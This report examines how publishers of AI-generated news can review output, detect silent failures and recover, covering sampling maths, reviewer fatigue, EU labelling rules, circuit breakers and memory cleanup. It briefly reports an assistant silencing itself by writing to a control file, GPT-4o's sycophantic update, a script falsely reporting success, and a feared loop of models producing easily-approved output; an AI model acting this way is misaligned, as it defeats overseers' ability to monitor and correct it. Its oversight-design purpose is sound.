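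The case does not prove that the testers' impressions are generally reliable. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they objected to every release, their objection to this one would be weak evidence of a problem. But a brief delay would have done much less harm than sending a flawed model to all of ChatGPT's users, so even a moderately reliable warning could have justified a delay.

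A human reviewer is a checkpoint only if they can block a release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could already stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and testers' unease about tone had no fixed consequence. A publisher can close this gap by making a reviewer's objection stop publication automatically, and letting a named person overrule it only if they record a reason. After a few months, the publisher can see from these records whether the reviewer or the person overruling them was right more often.

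### How many articles to read

The number of articles a reviewer needs to read depends on how common the bad ones are. If a share *p* of articles is bad, a randomly chosen article is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such articles are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad article is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad article. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of them, *cp* replaces *p* in the formula. The last column of the table uses *c* = 0.5:

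| Share of articles that are bad | Articles to read if the reviewer misses none | Articles to read if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula treats the supply of articles as unlimited. If exactly four of a single day's 400 articles are bad, a perfect reviewer would need to read 211 of the 400 to find at least one bad article with the same confidence.

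A reviewer who misses half of the bad articles can make up for it by reading about twice as many articles, but only if every bad article is equally likely to be caught. If the reviewer always spots garbled text but never spots a false quotation, reading more articles would turn up more garbled text and still no false quotations. Catching those requires a change in the review process, such as having the reviewer compare every quotation with a transcript.

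The same arithmetic limits what an operator can conclude from a clean sample. When *p* is small, the chance of a sample with no errors, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. An operator who finds no errors in *n* articles can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above roughly 3/*n*. After reading 30 articles and finding no errors, a perfect reviewer can rule out rates above about 10 percent. A reviewer who misses half the errors can rule out only rates above about 19 percent.

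Suppose an editor at the hypothetical site, which publishes 400 articles a day, reads ten of them at random each day. A fault that ruins 20 percent of the output has an 89 percent chance of appearing in the first day's sample. A fault that affects 1 percent takes ten days to find on average, and by then the site has published about 40 bad articles. If the editor overlooks the fault in half of the bad articles they read, the averages rise to 20 days and 80 articles.

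Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread failures but poor at filtering out rare errors. A half-hour weekly session at three minutes an article would cover ten of the site's 2,800 weekly articles. Wu's assistant produced far less, so the same half hour covered a much larger share of its output. Spreading the reading over the week also helps, since a fault that begins on Tuesday may otherwise go unseen until the next Monday.

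### Which articles to read

An operator can sample at random, concentrate on risky articles, or read whatever triggers an automated alarm. Suppose 40 of the site's daily articles are high-risk because they quote people or give health advice, and four of these contain a serious error. The other 360 contain one serious error between them. The table compares ways to choose 20 articles. The last column supposes that a new fault suddenly ruins a fifth of the low-risk articles, such as weather reports and match results:

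| How the editor chooses 20 articles | Serious errors in the sample on an ordinary day | Chance that the sample includes the new fault |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.25 | 98% |
| 15 high-risk, 5 low-risk | 1.5 | 67% |
| 20 high-risk | 2 | 0% |

An editor who concentrates on risky articles finds up to eight times as many ordinary errors. But the operator has to judge the risks in advance, and an editor who reads only high-risk articles will never see the ruined weather reports. With the mixed sample, the editor finds three-quarters as many ordinary errors and still has a good chance of spotting the new fault on its first day.

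A mixed sample can mislead an operator estimating the site's overall error rate. Two errors in 20 articles give a sample error rate of 10 percent. If both came from the 15 high-risk articles, the estimated rate for that group is 13 percent. The group makes up a tenth of the site's output, so it adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

Alarm-triggered review uses editors' time efficiently when the alarm is informative. An editor might read the articles behind a sudden rise in one phrase, or those that a model judge has flagged. But a silent failure triggers no alarm, so an editor who reads only flagged articles will miss it for as long as the software does. Editors therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged articles, which lets them estimate how many bad articles the alarms miss.

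### Why reviewers miss errors

The assumption that a reviewer misses half of the errors is plausible, because experiments have found that people are poor at watching for rare events. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. If 1 percent of articles were bad, a reviewer who missed 30 percent of them would have to read 427 articles for a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one, compared with 299 for a reviewer who missed none.

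Some of those misses may have been hasty answers. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response, which suggests that participants had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". An editor who approves one sound article after another could fall into the same rhythm. Holding approved articles for a few minutes would let the editor reconsider. Reading an article differs from searching an image, though, so the exact miss rates may not carry over.

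People also monitor a system less carefully because it usually works, a problem called automation complacency. In a 1993 flight simulation study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They caught fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. An editor who also chooses topics, answers readers and manages advertising is in the more difficult position of monitoring alongside other work.

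### Do AI agents make their reviewers worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when the machine fails.

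The paper reports no new experiment, but some of the research it reviews applies directly to editing. People mistake a fluent style or citations for signs of accuracy. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Users who have to approve one action after another may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

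Other evidence is less direct. The paper cites a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this does not show that an editor would overlook more errors after a year of checking AI-written articles. Much of the research on lost skills also concerns people who let software do their work, while a reviewer who investigates each claim may keep or even improve those skills. The evidence that people trust automation too readily is therefore stronger than the evidence that reviewing its output permanently weakens their skills.

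Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor reviewing could affect the training of later models. A tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed output without checking it. The developer treats the approval as a sign of quality and trains the model to produce more output like it, which is even easier to approve without reading. They call this a potential feedback loop and offer no data showing that it has happened.

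Parts of the loop are plausible. The GPT-4o case is consistent with users' approval, when rewarded, making a model more agreeable, though OpenAI did not suggest that the users were tired or that their judgement had declined. The loop could form more directly in the guide pipeline described earlier, because its agent keeps notes on which structures the operator approved. If the operator approves a weak guide without reading it, the agent will record its structure as a preference and use it again. The operator could reduce this risk by having the agent learn only from reviews in which the reviewer left a specific comment or checked a source.

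The strongest objection is that people may adapt to AI agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge a search engine's results themselves, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission faster than people can easily follow. This reply is persuasive for an agent that is deleting files, but less so for a news pipeline, where the operator can hold an article until an editor has read it.

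### Testing and protecting the reviewer

An operator can measure a reviewer's attention by planting articles with known errors among those under review. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The software must block planted articles from publication whatever the reviewer decides, because otherwise a test could put a false story on the site.

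Planted errors also make bad articles less rare. A reviewer who reads 40 articles a day at a 1 percent error rate will see a real error about every two and a half days. Adding two planted articles a day raises the share of bad articles to nearly 6 percent. If reviewers miss some errors because they are rare, this should help them catch more real errors, provided the planted ones are similar. A reviewer who sees only planted spelling mistakes may learn to look only for those.

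The results take time to become informative. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 48 to 85 percent. At two planted errors a day, even this rough estimate takes ten working days.

Review times provide an earlier warning. Suppose an editor's typical time per article falls from six minutes to two while the approval rate stays at 98 percent. The editor may have become more efficient or stopped checking, and the catch rate on planted errors can help show which. Review time alone is a poor target, because an editor rewarded for long reviews can leave each page open. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

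Changes to the reviewer's job can reduce the need for surveillance. An editor can write down what the source supports before reading the article, so that the model's version does not shape the editor's judgement. Regular breaks and rotation between reviewing and ordinary reporting limit fatigue and preserve skills. The reviewer should not benefit from approving more articles, which is hard to arrange in a one-person newsroom. Columbia Journalism Review reports that editors who run local papers with the Daily News software pay at least $299 a month and share the subscription revenue. These editors therefore have a financial interest in publishing the articles they check.

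### How much time reviewers have

None of these measures will help if the reviewer has too little time. On 8 October 2026, Waugh reports, a single reporter's byline appeared on at least 52 articles at Quartz, probably totalling around 20,000 words. That leaves about nine minutes per article in an eight-hour day without breaks, or about 14 in a 12-hour day.

The average article would be about 385 words and take roughly a minute and a half to read. In the shorter day, that leaves seven or eight minutes per article to choose the subject, find sources, and generate, correct and publish the text. Verifying five claims at two minutes each would take ten minutes. The reporter's subjects that day ranged from stock markets and cybersecurity to the best dog breeds for children, so specialist knowledge could not have saved much time.

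This calculation does not prove that the articles contain errors. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, points out that publishing volume reveals little about accuracy and that AI-detection tools cannot establish how an article was written. Other people may also have worked on the articles without a byline. But one person doing all the work could not have checked most of the articles thoroughly.

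Other newsrooms give their editors similar amounts of time or have no editor at all. Omar Billawala runs three Daily News papers in California and spends four to six hours a day on them, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That is 80 to 120 minutes per paper, or 8 to 12 minutes per article if each paper publishes ten a day. Eleven of the company's 45 papers have no local editor. In *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, Kahn (2026) found the same range among publications built around AI, where some have editors who review every story and others have almost no human involvement.

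### The case against reviewing everything

Reading every article before publication may be the safest policy when output is as small as the guide pipeline's. At 400 articles a day, though, even a two-minute review of each may cost more than the articles earn.

Review also delays publication. If articles arrive evenly through the day and night and editors work a single eight-hour shift, two-thirds of the articles arrive when nobody is there and wait an average of eight hours for the next shift, or longer if the editors have a backlog to clear. By then a storm warning may be useless, or another publisher may have run the story first. Kahn reports that the AI-based site RuntimeWire published a story on OpenAI's runaway agents about six minutes after its founder gave the system a transcript, and three hours before *Wired*. The founder had judged the story newsworthy himself, so a human decision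 about one article can be quick.

The most serious objection to reviewing every article is that editors may start approving them without reading carefully. Suppose 20 of the 400 articles contain a serious error, and 12 of these are among the 80 riskiest. Editors could spend two minutes on each of the 400 articles or ten minutes on each of the 80. Either way takes 800 minutes. If a hurried review catches 20 percent of errors and a careful one catches 80 percent, editors would find four errors by reviewing everything and nine or ten by reviewing only the riskiest articles. These catch rates are invented, and a site would have to measure its own by planting errors. With these articles, reviewing everything would find more errors only if the hurried catch rate were more than 60 percent of the careful one, which here means above 48 percent.

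Selective review would still let through ten or 11 bad articles a day in this example, so an operator who cannot tolerate that number has to publish less or hire more editors. The operator can also exclude subjects in which an unreviewed mistake could do great harm. Redazione Zero, an Italian news site whose AI agents choose, write and check its stories, bans crime reporting, court reporting and medical advice. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets these rules but told Kahn that he approves no stories before publication. The rules limit the damage an error can do if the software classifies each story correctly.

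Full review is easier to justify for articles that can cause harm before anyone corrects them, such as those that accuse a named person of a crime or recommend a dose of medicine. A sensible policy would require approval for these articles and review of a sample of the rest, and would give the reviewer authority to trigger the site's stopping rules.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Human review also affects whether publishers in the European Union must label AI-generated text. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public services, health and consumer safety. A publisher need not add the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing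 it.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a grace period until 2 December covered only a different duty, which requires the makers of older AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. Publishers of text did not get this extra time, but they do not have to label text generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, though authorities can take a company's size into account.

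The European Commission (2026) approved the draft guidelines in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The duty in the Act applies regardless of the guidelines' status.

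The July text (European Commission, 2026) defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and requires at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without real engagement and merely having an editorial policy do not count. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

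The European Commission gives an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision as an example of text that needs a label without such review. The same rule would probably cover the 400-article site's council reports. If an editor properly reviews 20 articles a day, the exception can cover only those 20, and the site would have to label any of the other 380 that concern matters of public interest. Salmeri accepts responsibility for what Redazione Zero publishes, but the site's AI verifiers do not count as human review, so the exception does not seem to apply there either.

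An article can also lose the exception after approval, because the European Commission treats text as AI-generated again if an AI system substantively changes it after the editor has signed it off. A pipeline that rewrites an approved headline to attract more clicks could therefore create a duty to label the article. Software can guard against this by storing the approved version, comparing it with the live page, and sending any changed article back to the editor.

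The rule gives publishers a reason to review their articles but does not require it. A site can publish 400 unread articles a day and comply with Article 50(4) by labelling them. Readers can learn from the label how the site produced an article, but the label does not help the operator find out whether the council meeting took place.

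## Limiting the damage and recovering

Some bad articles will get past every check and every editor. The number a site publishes before somebody stops it is the product of three quantities:

bad articles published = articles per day × share that are bad × detection delay in days

Suppose a fault ruins 20 percent of the output of the hypothetical 400-article site, and publication stops as soon as someone able to act learns of it:

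| Articles per day | Caught after 1 day | Caught after 7 days | Caught after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 560 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 40 | 280 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 8 | 56 | 240 |

Publishing half as much halves the damage, however long a fault lasts. But to limit a 30-day fault to 80 bad articles, the site could publish only about 13 articles a day, so faster detection is usually more practical. Faster repair would help much less because, in Wu's experience, silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair.

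In the earlier example of an editor who reads ten of the 400 articles published each day, the site published about 40 bad articles before the editor found a fault that affected 1 percent of articles. If the editor spreads the reading through the day, the average is about 40 whatever percentage of articles the fault affects, because a rarer fault takes proportionally longer to find. Reading twice as many articles or publishing half as many would cut the average to about 20.

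### A ceiling on a runaway price

A fixed limit on an output can contain a failure that nobody has diagnosed. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print textbook into the millions, while used copies cost as little as $35.54.

Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule was plausible in isolation. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to buy one if a customer ordered it. Together, the rules multiplied the price each day by

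0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price of $134.97 that rises almost 27 percent a day passes $23 million in 51 days. A $1,000 ceiling would have stopped the increase on the ninth day. The software would only have had to compare the price with the ceiling, without any information about the other seller or the cause of the increase. It should also have suspended the listing and notified someone, since $1,000 was still far too much for the book.

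Profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Somebody had corrected the output but apparently left the loop in place, since the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*).

A content pipeline can similarly limit how many times a phrase airs in a day or what share of articles cover one topic. These limits catch only faults that show up in a number, so they would miss a story about an invented council meeting.

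### Circuit breakers and publishing caps

A circuit breaker in a content pipeline can suspend publication automatically when a monitored value crosses a threshold, much as the one in Wu's system cut off a failing model provider. On the 400-article site, a script could check every hour how many new articles have no retrieved sources. If the count exceeds its limit, the script sets a switch to "stopped" and alerts a named person. The publishing step checks the switch before releasing each article and holds the article if the switch is set to "stopped" or can't be read. After repairing the fault, the person releases a few new articles and reads them before restoring normal publication. If the breaker catches the 20 percent fault within an hour, about three bad articles are published instead of 80.

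Some warnings don't justify stopping the whole pipeline. The monitor in Khurana's data-processing system can return one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. A news site could pause a topic whose sources look inadequate and keep publishing on the others.

The writing model must not be able to change the switch. Wu's assistant silenced itself for 13 hours by saving notes in a control file, and his software now blocks the model's file tools from writing to such files. A breaker that can stop the pipeline but can't repair it is also safer. Wu's operators built a tool that compared the job schedule with a list of registered jobs and corrected any differences. A bug in the tool created duplicate schedule entries three times, until they restricted its audits to reporting.

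A publishing cap is a simpler safeguard. If a pipeline usually publishes 400 articles a day and a faulty retry loop starts submitting thousands, a cap of 420 will hold back most of them. The cap doesn't stop faulty articles among the usual 400, but the operator can add narrower caps, such as a limit of five articles a day that name a private individual.

### Staged release

Many faults begin with a deliberate change. In a staged release, the operator tries a change on a small part of the output or audience before extending it. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20 percent of requests. If it handles only 5 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1 percent. The operator has to measure the new version separately, because such a small rise in the overall rate might look like ordinary noise. Google also advises running the old and new versions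 at the same time, as in the holdout test described earlier.

The 400-article site could try a new prompt on 20 articles a day and show them to a small group of readers. If a fifth are bad, that is four bad articles a day, and an editor has time to read all 20. Automated checks can catch cruder faults before publication. Khurana's system tests its code on 10 rows of data, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the full dataset.

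Changes to settings need the same precautions as changes to software. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted service for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, another failure affected roughly 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both followed changes to settings that reached the whole network almost instantly, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. In a content pipeline, the settings include the prompts, the topic ranking and any strategy file. The guide pipeline described earlier rewrites its strategy file twice a week, and each rewrite affects all later posts.

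The effects of a feedback loop may appear only after the trial ends. The Gemini radio station's catchphrase first aired 20 days after the change of model, so a one-week trial would have missed it. The comparison can also become unreliable if both versions take their style examples from the site's latest articles. The old version will start copying the new one, and the difference between them will shrink even as both get worse. Google therefore recommends checking output against absolute standards as well as comparing the versions. Drift needs other safeguards because there is no new version to test.

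### Approvals that expire

Circuit breakers, caps and staged trials all depend on someone choosing what to watch. An expiring approval depends less on that choice, because the site's permission to publish lapses after a fixed period, such as seven days, unless a named person renews it. If everyone forgets about the pipeline, it stops publishing instead of continuing unattended.

To renew the approval, the person should have to read some recent articles. A random sample of 15 would include at least one bad article 96 percent of the time if 20 percent of articles were bad, but only 14 percent of the time if 1 percent were. If approval is renewed weekly and the reader catches the problem at the first renewal, a fault that makes 20 percent of articles bad can produce at most 560 bad articles.

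People may renew without reading the articles. The software could require a comment on each one, though a determined person can still write comments without reading. A healthy site could also stop because the person who renews it is on holiday, so a second person should be able to renew, and both should get a reminder the day before renewal is due.

### When to stop and when to continue

Engineers say that a component fails closed if it stops when in doubt and fails open if it continues. The better choice depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the chance that an article is false, *V* the value of publishing it if it is sound, and *H* the harm if it is false. Holding the article loses (1 − *p*)*V* on average, and publishing it costs *pH*. Publishing is better only if

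*p* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

The values in the table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

| Article | Value if sound | Harm if false | Hold if the chance of falsehood exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match result | $2 | $10 | 17% |
| Council report | $2 | $100 | 2% |
| Accusation against a named person | $2 | $20,000 | 0.01% |

Holding an article does even less harm when it isn't urgent, because the only loss is the delay. Storm warnings are harder to handle because a false or late one can hurt people. The site could link to the official warning while an editor checks the generated text.

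Cloudflare has more reason to continue, because stopping makes its customers' websites unreachable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* quotes the company's admission that it had applied "hard-fail logic" incorrectly. If new settings are unreadable, its software now tries the last working version, which the company calls failing stale. If that version is also unavailable, the software fails open or closed, depending on what engineers chose for that component. The bot detector, for example, fails open, because letting some bots through does less harm than blocking everyone.

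A pipeline can likewise fail open at some steps and closed at others. If the step that suggests related articles crashes, the site can publish without suggestions, but if the fact check crashes, the pipeline should hold the article. Wu's record includes a guard that was wrongly designed to fail open. When the missing import described earlier broke new validation steps in eight scripts, the guard skipped them all, and the tests kept passing.

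### Alarms that don't depend on the pipeline

A breaker that stops publication must also alert a person, and a fault can disable the alarm along with the system. In one of Wu's incidents, the gateway that carries messages between the assistant and its user was down for nine hours. Three alarms should have reported it. A quiet-hours filter suppressed messages on both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program, which checked that the gateway was running, wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. The third, a restart script, reported success without checking whether the gateway worked. The site that publishes 400 articles a day would publish 150 in nine hours.

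Wu concluded that an alert must never depend on the component whose failure it reports. A gateway that is down can't deliver the alert about its own failure. The rule is sound but would not have been enough that night, because a separate channel behind the same quiet-hours filter would also have stayed silent. The operator has to test the whole route by causing failures both day and night and confirming that somebody's phone rings.

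The tools used for repair also need to be independent of the system they repair. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own products to reach their tools, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. A small publisher may only need a way to suspend publication from the web host's control panel when the pipeline's own dashboard doesn't respond.

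### Restoring a version and clearing its history

Once publication has stopped, the operator should copy the logs and establish when the fault began, because restoring last week's version won't help if the fault is a month old. The saved version has to include the prompts, settings and topic ranking as well as the model. Restoration takes time even when everything is available. OpenAI, for example, needed roughly 24 hours to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

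If only the model is replaced, the new one will read the same history, retrieve the same false articles and follow a ranking based on the clicks those articles received. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested the effect of bad records on AgentDriver, a driving agent that retrieves past cases as examples. When the researchers added errors to its initial memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though the agent added no new records. Replacing the model may still end a stylistic habit, as the sudden change at the Grok radio station suggests, but the false articles will remain in the archive.

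Cleaning the history is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 planning tasks after an agent had saved a wrong value, then had other models continue from the same point. The table shows how many of the next few items they got right:

| What the new model saw | Items right |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
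| A history rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| The original history plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original history plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

The wrong value remained saved in every case. Some of the note's benefit is unsurprising, because the note gave the answer to the erroneous item, which was usually scored. But the rewritten history contained the same answer and made the results worse, possibly because the new model treated the item as finished.

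A second experiment varied whether an earlier database change had happened. When the change had not happened, a message reporting success lowered the task completion rate to 28 percent, from 45 percent with a message reporting failure. When the change had happened, the success message raised the rate from 38 to 49 percent. The site should therefore correct or withdraw a false article before telling the pipeline that the problem is fixed. Until then, the history should contain a plain note of what is wrong. The site can just delete repeated phrases from the history.

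### Removing bad items from storage

Deleting a false article may leave its content in later ones. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows this with a chatbot whose user mentions living in Paris. The chatbot's context held only the last five messages, yet it still used the location after the user's message had dropped out, because one of its own replies contained the information. Ohrimenko's rule is to delete the message, every reply generated with it in the context, every reply generated with any of those in the context, and so on. This requires a record of what the context contained for each reply.

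Under that rule, the pipeline's design determines how much the operator has to delete. If the site that publishes 400 articles a day puts its ten latest articles in every prompt, one false article affects the next ten directly and all later ones indirectly, which amounts to about 4,000 articles after ten days. If each prompt contains only that day's sources, the operator needs to trace only the articles generated with the false one as a source.

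Deleting too much can also do harm. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested three models on answering questions after software had removed facts it classified as out of date. With perfect classification, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points. At the lowest reliability tested, it reduced accuracy by about 18 points, and wrongly deleting a needed fact did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one. Publishing differs from answering questions because a false fact can also harm the person it concerns. A reasonable compromise is to quarantine suspect articles, so that the pipeline can't retrieve or train on them but an editor can restore the sound ones.

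If the operator has already trained a model on bad articles, removing them from storage will not change that model. The operator has to return to a version trained before the fault and retrain it on the cleaned collection. The operator should also remove clicks on the bad articles from the topic ranking, or the site will keep choosing the subjects that made them popular.

### Correcting the pages and starting again

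After a 30-day fault, the site has 12,000 new articles, 2,400 of them bad. Checking all 12,000 at two minutes each would take 400 hours, and many of the errors would take more than two minutes to verify. If the logs record the sources and settings behind each article, a script may be able to narrow the search to those that passed through the faulty step. Without such a record, the safest course is to withdraw all 12,000 and restore articles as editors clear them.

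The operator should correct a faulty page at the same address and state what was wrong, rather than silently delete it, so that returning readers learn of the error. Other sites may have copied the article, and the pipeline's web search could retrieve a copy as an apparently independent source. The operator can ask those sites for corrections and block the pipeline from retrieving the copies.

The repaired pipeline should restart in stages. If it publishes 20 articles a day for three days and an editor checks all 60 against their sources without finding an error, the operator can rule out an error rate above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 400 articles a day, a 5 percent error rate would still mean about 20 bad articles daily, so the operator may want a longer trial before restoring full output.
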